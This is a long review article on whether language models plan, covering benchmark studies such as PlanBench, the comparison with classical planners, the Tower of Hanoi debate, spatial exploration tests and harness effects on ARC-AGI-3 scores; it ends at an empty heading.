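Here s is a complete response, I is the prompt, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(s) is the probability the model assigns to that response for this kind of task in general, and P(I | s) is how well the response fits the prompt. If the prompt is slightly unfamiliar, many responses seem to fit it about equally well, so P(s) dominates. As the model writes, its own, more familiar text accumulates in the context window. The fit to the prompt then counts for more, and the plan shifts until it settles.

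In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B guessed the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row, in 69 sequences with different starting values. The researchers tried to predict later guesses from the models' vectors. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions made eight tokens ahead, or about three guesses, improved as the sequence went on. By the end, they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

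These figures fit the theory but do not establish planning. The models ran at temperature zero, so a sequence could have fallen into a repetitive pattern. In that case, Hanna and Ameisen's example of even numbers would apply. Each regression also had only 69 data points and several thousand possible predictors, which makes a good fit by chance more likely.

In the second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the series. The researchers then gave them only their own 64 numbers and asked for more. If unfamiliar text causes the false start, the first new number should be closer to the true mean the second time. These are Llama's averages over 100 runs:

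| True mean | First number after real samples | First number after its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Llama did make a false start after real samples. Its first number was significantly off in six of the seven conditions, and later numbers moved back towards the true mean. With its own samples, its first number was much closer to the true mean when that mean was 10 or 0, but further from it when the mean was 30 or −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two rounds was statistically significant. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the pattern holds for ordinary prose. Neither task has a goal or alternative routes to it, so both test anticipation more than planning as defined here.

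### A short horizon, and what training rewards

All these findings show models looking only a short way ahead. Choosing "an" involves looking one word ahead, rhyming a couplet involves looking one line ahead, and the height experiment measured eight tokens. The paths in *ALPINE* are longer, but the models mostly failed when they had to join segments themselves. The rhyme results refute the idea that a language model never looks past its next word, but they provide little evidence about whether one can plan a route through 15 rooms, where each choice changes which choices come next.

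Next-token training allows planning because the next token often depends on what comes later. The correct probability of "an" is the total probability of all continuations that begin with it, including "an accountant" and "an auditor". A perfect predictor would therefore have to account for whole continuations, at least in effect. It could do so without planning, since frequencies learned from similar sentences often give the same answer.

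Training does not guarantee planning either, partly because of a practice called teacher forcing. During pre-training, the model predicts each token from the real text so far, not from its own output. If it wrongly predicts "a", the text still supplies "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict, so the model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is also hard to learn because each kind of task needs its own mechanism, so models may acquire it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their errors. They expect more pressure to plan when a model learns by reinforcement from its own text, since a bad first step can then make it lose the reward.

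## How reasoning models do on written planning problems

Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning on text they generate themselves, the kind of training that Hanna and Ameisen expected to encourage planning. The most direct test would be to give these models the six rooms and the community graphs from 2023, but nobody appears to have published the results of doing so. The evidence therefore comes from similar tasks, such as finding routes in other written graphs, rearranging blocks, and moving disks between pegs. In most of these tests, the prompt describes the whole situation and a program checks the answer step by step.

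### Routes through a described graph

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison, because it tests the same model, the small open model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on and off. On a mix of problems about graphs with 31 to 50 nodes, the model scored 0.10 without reasoning and 0.63 with it. On graphs with 51 to 80 nodes, it scored 0.07 and 0.27. All these graphs are larger than any in the 2023 study, where the largest had 21 nodes. The network is the same in both modes, so its architecture cannot explain the low scores without reasoning. However, the problems include more than route finding, and even with reasoning the model failed most problems on the larger graphs.

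*GraphOmni* (2025) tests whether models can find the shortest path. On graphs with 50 to 100 nodes, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini found it in about 69% of cases, and Qwen-2.5-72B, an ordinary chat model, in about 33%. The models differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap is harder to interpret. For comparison, GPT-4 found fewer than half of the longer paths in the small graphs tested in 2023.

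The number of nodes is only a rough guide to difficulty. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) uses a measure called lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to decide on the next step. If two corridors of 20 rooms start from a lobby and only one leads to the chest, a visitor has to look about 20 rooms ahead to choose the right door. The route beyond that door is still about 20 rooms long, but each next step is obvious, so a long plan can consist almost entirely of easy choices.

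### Blocksworld and its disguise

Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a problem that researchers in automated planning have used for decades to test planning programs. Blocks stand on a table in towers. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and take only the top block of a tower. It has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from another.

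Suppose block C is on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a single tower with A on B and B on C. The hand could put B on C immediately, which achieves half the goal but buries A under both. Or it could move C to the table and put A on B, but then B is covered and can't go onto C. Either way it has to undo its work. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
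3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the starting facts, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. A checking program can then carry out a plan one action at a time and reject it at the first illegal step.

A language model has probably been trained on many Blocksworld solutions, and words like "unstack" may prompt it to repeat them. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but changes the names of the objects and relations. "Unstack C from A" might become "fep q7 x2". Ordinary planning programs ignore what names mean, so the renaming doesn't affect them. If a language model does worse on the disguised version, it may have been repeating remembered solutions, or it may have lost hints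 that help with real planning. If it does equally well, it must be working from the stated rules, unless it has recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld.

### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning problems in ordinary English. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) summarizes the results that followed. Early models often produced plans that looked plausible but failed when a program checked them, especially when the problems were disguised. Chains of thought helped with Blocksworld only when the prompt was narrowly tailored to the problem.

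In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench. It did much better than earlier models but remained unreliable on larger and disguised problems. o1-preview also recognised only 27% of the Blocksworld problems that had no solution.

PlanBench is too small to show much about later models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and none needs more than 16 steps.

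### Language models against planning programs

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each language model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had one attempt and no tools. The researchers compared the models with LAMA, a widely used planning program, and with DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which won two tracks of the 2023 competition. These programs had 30 minutes per task.

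| Solver | Tasks solved, of 360 | Tasks solved when disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 is a chat model from 2025, and GPT-5 came out a few months later. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably accounts for most of the improvement between them.

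Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost to it in the other four, so a different mix of domains could have reversed the overall ranking. In Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, Gemini solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, where several planetary vehicles have to divide up their work, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats.

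Sokoban is a better test of looking ahead than Blocksworld. An agent pushes boxes through a grid to marked squares and can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Blocksworld, the model often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works, requires no search, and gives the shortest plan for the three-block example. The model still has to keep track of every block, but it has few choices to make.

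Several plans had more than 200 steps. GPT-5 produced the longest, a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator carrying passengers between floors.

In its chains of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but never the other four. Under the disguise it lost seven tasks out of 141 in the domains it never identified, and a net seven out of 104 in the ones it did. If it depended on recognising the puzzle, it should have lost a larger share in the domains it never identified, so memory of familiar puzzles explains little of its success. GPT-5 is a different case, since it lost a quarter of its solved tasks under the disguise.

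Language models need far more computing resources than planning programs. The planning programs needed one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. Disguising the tasks increased the computation needed, and on some disguised tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro used all 65,536 reasoning tokens it was allowed. Planning programs also remain clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan.

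### How good the plans are

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, examined plan quality more closely. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan they could calculate. In most of them, each tower contains at most one of the blocks that belong in the goal. Every block lying on top of a goal block costs two actions to remove, and each goal block after the first costs two actions to put in place. The shortest plan therefore has

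C = 2 × (total number of blocks in the way) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

steps. In one problem with 50 blocks, the model had to put block b3 on block b16. Seven blocks lay on b3 and three on b16, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps.

Finding those seven blocks is much like finding a route through rooms. The prompt describes the towers only as a shuffled list of pairs, such as "b34 is on b3" and "b26 is on b34", with unrelated facts in between. The model has to join seven of these pairs to work out which blocks are stacked on b3. A summary of Gemini's reasoning lists all seven in the right order. In 2023, GPT-4 could list single connections but often failed to join them.

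Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that it works through the towers one block at a time. Its failures were concentrated among its longest chains of thought.

They also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with the table as a central node and each tower as a branch. Gemini could still produce shortest plans in this form, but it began to fail earlier, at around 90 goal blocks, and failed consistently after 150.

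The abstract makes the results sound better than they are. It describes the model as following the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision", but in the series with a growing number of goal blocks, Gemini solved only about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for 21%. When each tower held two goal blocks, it solved about as many problems but found the shortest plan for only 10%, and its plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it had learned an efficient method for the simple arrangement and used a cruder one elsewhere.

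LAMA began to fail at around 25 goal blocks, well before Gemini. But the comparison may have put planning programs at a disadvantage. The other planning program that Bohnet and colleagues tested, which searches for the shortest plan, had 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. Bohnet and colleagues also credit earlier language models with Blocksworld plans for up to 477 blocks and Rovers plans of up to 1,194 steps. In the tables of Corrêa and colleagues, 477 is the number of blocks in the largest Blocksworld task, and 1,194 is the number of steps in LAMA's longest Rovers plan.

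### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave four puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and to OpenAI's o3-mini. They made each puzzle larger step by step and collected 25 answers from each model at every size.

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to move the whole stack to another peg. To free the largest disk, the player first has to move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards has to move them again onto the largest one. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

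M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must change sides by sliding or jumping forwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld with a limited number of stacks.

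| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 for n checkers of each colour | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for 3 pairs | mostly at 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | grows roughly in step with the number of blocks | about 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they were well under their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put a complete solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt. The models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same sizes.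 The researchers concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

#### Impossible crossings and long answers

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One indisputable objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing for not solving impossible problems. They later dropped those puzzles but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

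Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limits. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so an answer for 12 disks needs about 41,000 and one for 13 disks about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000 for Claude and DeepSeek. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the full answer takes only about 2,600 tokens. In an updated version, Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stop early to avoid long answers, a reason given explicitly in some outputs. But stopping early would only leave the list of moves unfinished. It doesn't explain the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues recorded, the first of which typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks.

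Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the procedure, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so it's unclear whether they could have worked it out themselves.

#### Small errors in a long procedure

A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. A solver that gets 99% of its moves right will complete a 31-move puzzle about 73% of the time, but a 255-move puzzle 8% of the time. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle in which the disks' labels no longer matched their sizes. Accuracy fell steeply as the required number of moves grew,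 as a model of accumulating random errors predicts.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything. If a model typically goes wrong after 40 or 50 moves with eight disks, it gets about 98% of its moves right. At that rate it should solve the five-disk puzzle little more than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so errors must become more frequent as the puzzle grows. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. They took this as evidence against random sampling as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate, since a model can make mistakes while always picking its most likely token.

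#### Reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks. They usually kept to the rules but moved disks back and forth without finishing.

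Results on River Crossing were very different once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can come back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Partners always stay together, so the safety rule is never broken. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and a careless early crossing can make a later one impossible.

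Newer models did better, but not on every puzzle. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro handled River Crossing at every level of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Nearly every model still failed at the higher levels of Checker Jumping.

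*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how MAKER, a system built around language models, completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This shows that language models' errors need not limit the length of a solution, though it doesn't show that a single model could do this unaided.

#### What survives of the Apple study

The accuracy of early 2025 models did collapse at about eight disks, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found the same collapse under fairer conditions. The finding that a written procedure didn't help also still holds. Together, these results show that the models were unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures.

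The larger claim about planning is much weaker, because the Tower of Hanoi hardly requires any. A player can solve it by moving the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, then making the only legal move that leaves that disk alone, and repeating these two steps. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even, and the player never has to look ahead. River Crossing with a boat for two or three people is a better test of planning, and several models failed it with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro later did well on this puzzle, so the early failures were not evidence of a fixed limit of reasoning models.

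### Let the model propose and a program check

Kambhampati has argued since 2023 that language models cannot plan but can help with planning. According to Bohnet and colleagues, his reason is that the models lack an internal model of the world, an idea close to the missing cognitive map of the 2023 study. His remedy, which he calls LLM-Modulo, adds a separate program to check the model's plans. The language model proposes a plan, and the checker carries it out on a formal description of the task. If a step is illegal, the model receives the error and tries again.

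Under this proposal, the system can be reliable even if the model isn't, because a sound checker never approves an invalid plan. If a model gets a plan right only 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one valid plan, which the checker will approve. A model that checks its own work offers no such guarantee, because it can overlook the same mistake twice. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, earlier experiments found that self-criticism made plans worse while outside checkers made them better.

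Newer results undermine the claim that models cannot produce plans on their own. Corrêa and colleagues also used a checking program, but only to mark the answers. The models received no feedback from it and had no second attempt, so Gemini 3.1 Pro produced all 245 of its valid plans on its own. Self-criticism has become more useful too. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains without an outside checker, on problems that included disguised Blocksworld.

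The evidence supports the practical advice much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user without a checker could not easily tell which plans were sound. Checking a plan also takes little computation compared with producing one. But it requires a correct formal description of the task, which is available for Blocksworld but rarely for a wedding or a research project.

### Planning or following a recipe

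The best of these results meet the definition of planning as choosing actions by using a model of their consequences. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks, so the models had no existing plan to repeat, and the models had to write the whole plan before any action was carried out. Writing a valid plan of 200 steps requires knowing what each action changes, because one wrong belief about the position of a truck or a box will usually make a later action illegal. The models also solved tasks whose wording had been disguised, so they were probably not just matching familiar phrases.

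The definition also requires that the predicted consequences affect the choice. This is clearest in domains like Sokoban, where some moves are irreversible. It is less clear when a model follows a general recipe, such as moving all the blocks to the table. A recipe can be a sensible choice, and human experts often use them, but a score doesn't show whether the model compared it with anything else. Scores also don't show where the model's map is represented. Gemini's steady 47 tokens per step suggest that it does much of its planning in its written chain of thought, and researchers have not been able to examine its internal states.

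These benchmarks also include nothing like the revaluation and detour tests of 2023. Each problem is new, so a model has to do more route finding but never has to revise an existing plan. A model could do well on all of them and still keep using an outdated route when conditions change.

Models also do poorly on problems that have no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and gave them to four models with various prompting methods. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks, but the models recognised an impossible one in fewer than 10% of attempts. Recognising that no plan exists can be harder than finding one, since it may require ruling out every possible plan. The four models included the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models may do better.

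The same researchers also let the models act step by step. A model could look up the task and the current state at any time, but one illegal action ended the attempt. This should not have been harder, because a model could read the description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. Even so, no model solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks. Most failures came from illegal actions, and the models changed the state far more often than they checked it.

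## How models do when they must explore before they can plan

In nearly all the planning tests so far, the model had a complete description of the situation before it had to choose. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledged that people in the original experiments had learned their environments piece by piece. Tolman's rats started with even less, since they did not know there was food to find.

Suppose a visitor enters the lobby of the six-room building without having read anything about it. She sees two doors. Each step shows her one more room, which she has to fit to the rooms she remembers. If she comes to a room with a blue carpet, she has to decide whether it is the blue room she passed earlier or a different one. If she mistakes a different room for the earlier one, her map will join two places that are far apart, and routes she plans through them can fail.

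She also has to decide where to look. Suppose she has found the 10 dollars in room 5 and has never opened the other door. If she will visit the building only once more, trying the other door earns her more on average only if she thinks the chance of finding 50 dollars there is above 1 in 5. If she will come back ten times, a chance of 1 in 40 is enough, because she can use what she learns on the first visit in the other nine. Planning from a description never involves this choice, because there is nothing left to find out.

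### A walk first, then questions

Apple researchers built a set of tests around classic experiments on animals and people. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, answered the question in their title with "Not yet". Their benchmark, SPACE, has 15 tasks. Five of them concern whole environments. The model first watches a walk through one of ten layouts, some taken from Tolman and later maze studies. It then has to do the following:

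- judge the direction from one landmark to another
- judge the straight-line distances between landmarks
- pick the correct sketch map
- retrace the route it was shown
- find a shortcut that the walk did not use

The first three are multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%. In the last two, the model moves through the environment itself and sees a new view after each action. Scores on these two depend on both success and path length, so a model that wanders to the goal scores lower than one that goes straight there.

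The walk comes in three formats, which help to distinguish errors in perception from errors in the map a model builds. The first shows what a camera sees at the walker's position. The second shows a simplified overhead view of the 2.5 by 2.5 metres around the walker, coloured like a Pac-Man level. The third turns this overhead view into an array of text characters, for language models that cannot process images.

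On key tasks about whole environments, models that accept images scored close to chance, even with the overhead view. That view removes perspective, so poor reading of three-dimensional scenes cannot fully explain the low scores. The other ten tasks are about objects and small arrangements, like those in paper-and-pencil tests. The strongest models did much better on some of these, particularly tests of attention and working memory presented as text, but stayed near chance on others, such as mentally rotating a shape or completing a maze.

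Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of animals' spatial intelligence. Their result is more direct evidence than the 2023 scores that the models lack cognitive maps, because the models have to assemble the layout from partial views. But the walkthrough follows a route someone else chose, so it doesn't test whether the models can decide where to explore. The study appeared at a conference in early 2025, before most of today's reasoning models existed.

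### Exploring city blocks

*Thinking on Maps* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that must explore a map itself. The researchers took small areas of 15 cities in China, North America and Europe from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and turned each into a grid of 20 by 20 cells with roads, numbered intersections and between 9 and 21 places of interest. At each step, the agent observes only the cells around it. After exploring, it plans routes between places and answers questions about directions, distances, which places are close together and where they are most densely packed.

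The researchers varied how the agent explored, how it stored what it had seen and how they prompted it to reason. The way it explored affected what it saw but made little difference to its answers. The form of its memory mattered much more, and agents planned routes substantially better when their notes kept observations in order or recorded them as a graph of connected places. Some prompts for step-by-step reasoning also helped, and in the traces the researchers examined, the agent explicitly rebuilt the layout instead of guessing.

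These findings fit those of Qin and colleagues, whose models stored pairwise links and joined them only when a question required it. A written graph keeps the links in one place, ready to be joined. Exploration may have had a weak effect partly because the maps were small. An agent on a 20-by-20 grid can see much of the area whichever way it walks, but in a real city a bad strategy could leave whole districts unseen.

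Wei and colleagues also found that newer and larger models stopped improving beyond a certain level of ability. They infer that progress will require mechanisms designed for spatial representation, not just bigger models. This is close to the 2023 argument. But a plateau among 2025 models is a risky basis for a forecast, as the 2026 scores on other exploration tasks show.

### Finding where a picture was taken

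*Planning with the Views* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that uses scans of real rooms. The model gets a picture of part of a room and must find where the camera was when it was taken. It also has a top-down picture of the room and controls a virtual camera, which starts from a different view and can move half a metre or rotate 30 degrees at a time, in any direction. The model has up to ten turns and can make several movements in each. After each turn, it sees the new view and the camera's coordinates. To succeed, it must give a final position within half a metre of the correct one and an orientation within 30 degrees.

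The researchers measure the difficulty of a problem by combining the two kinds of movement:

d = √((distance / 0.5 m)² + (angle / 30°)²)

If the target is 1.5 metres away and turned by 60 degrees, d = √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6, close to the test's average of 3.7. These plans are short, because d is roughly the length of the shortest sequence of movements.

Two easier tasks check whether the models understand the movements. In one, the model reads a sequence of movements and chooses the resulting view from four pictures. In the other, it sees two views and chooses the sequence that connects them. Here are the results for some of the 13 models, in percent:

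| Model | Choose the resulting view | Choose the movements | Find the camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 23.3 | 25.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 53.2 | 50.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.9 | 49.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 45.5 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7 | 41.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.4 | 24.3 | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a sharp gap between following a path and planning one. The raw scores exaggerate the gap, because a model has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right picture but almost no chance of guessing the right camera position. A model that knew the answer 38% of the time and guessed otherwise would score about 53% on the first task, so a fairer comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro is 38% against 20%. There is still a gap, but the raw scores also overstate how well the models followed movements.

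The best evidence about planning comes from how the models succeeded. In more than 90% of the successful runs, the model moved around until the target view came into sight, and only then matched it and gave its answer. A planner with a usable map would often work out from the top-down picture where the photograph was taken, and go there. In the hedge maze, too, some of the people who reached the right object had probably just come across it.

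Some models did better with more turns. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 10.8% to 17.7% when given 20 turns instead of 10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than two points. Going from 20 to 30 turns added little for any of the four models tested. Sharper images improved the search by two points at most, and the researchers conclude that the obstacle is reasoning, not perception. That conclusion may be too simple, because with the sharper images GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 Beta did 13 to 14 points worse at choosing the movements. What the models get from a picture seems to depend a good deal on how it is drawn.

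#### Learning from aimless movement

The researchers then tried to train the ability into Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Two versions of ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 2.5% to only 3.2% and 5.2%, because it succeeded so rarely that it almost never received a reward to learn from.

Their solution uses failed searches, which still correctly show which view follows each movement. The researchers joined the model's own explorations into a graph, with views as nodes and movements as links. The graph contains routes that the model had never travelled in one go. They turned these routes into worked examples, trained the model on them, let it explore again, and repeated the process. The model scored 47.8% in test rooms it had not trained on, more than twice the score of the best commercial model in the study.

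This resembles latent learning in Tolman's rats. It also counts against premise 4, that the architecture is to blame, because training alone raised the same network's score almost twentyfold. However, a program outside the model built the graph and found the routes, so the model learned from a map it had not made. The choice of exploration data also mattered, as a graph made from random movements brought the model to only 13.0%.

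### Games without instructions

Unlike the tests set in city blocks and rooms, which have a clear task, ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no rules and no goal. It is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives at each step a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. It has to find out which cells form an object, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games get harder over several levels.

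To set a standard, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding the baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of human games that the average tester scored 48%. This is below 100% because some players fail a level, and half of those who complete it need at least the median number of actions.

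Counting actions makes this a test of exploration as well as planning. An agent that tries everything will eventually find the exit, but it will use many actions to do so.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The best scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. By then, much of the argument was about the software around the models.

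### What the adapted setup supplied

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness shows it the grid, passes on its moves and determines how much of the past it can still read. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private chain of thought after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

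OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the chain of thought in the context window, and the other, compaction, replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models do best with its own settings, but ARC Prize later confirmed an even larger effect. ARC Prize now reports two scores. In the standard setup, which is the same for all developers, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move, and compaction summarizes the history in long games.

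| Model | Release in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list does not label the setups, but 97.7% is so far above the model's standard score that it must come from an adapted setup.

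Comparing scores from different setups gives the wrong idea of how fast the models improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing the age of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which is still a very large increase for two months.

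With the extra memory of the adapted setup, the level of reasoning effort hardly mattered, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". In the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at the highest level and 17.5% at "low", but 35.2% at "none". One possible explanation is that a model with no hidden reasoning reasons in the visible text, which the standard setup preserves. At "low", its reasoning would be hidden and lost after each move. If so, much of the difference between the setups comes from whether the model can still see its earlier reasoning.

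#### Does this count as help?

The adapted setup contains no map, search program or information about the game, and it preserves only what comes from the model's own play. Deleting the reasoning is like making a person in a maze forget their thoughts after every step while leaving them a list of their turns, and few psychologists would use such a test to decide whether someone can plan.

On the other hand, Momennejad and colleagues restricted their claim to models without extra memory, and compaction is a kind of extra memory. The network alone did not achieve the 100% "out of the box", but the phrase could also include the two settings, since OpenAI supplies ChatGPT with both switched on. This dispute does not affect the standard scores. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% using only the notes it chose to keep, in games whose rules it had to discover.

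#### The notes

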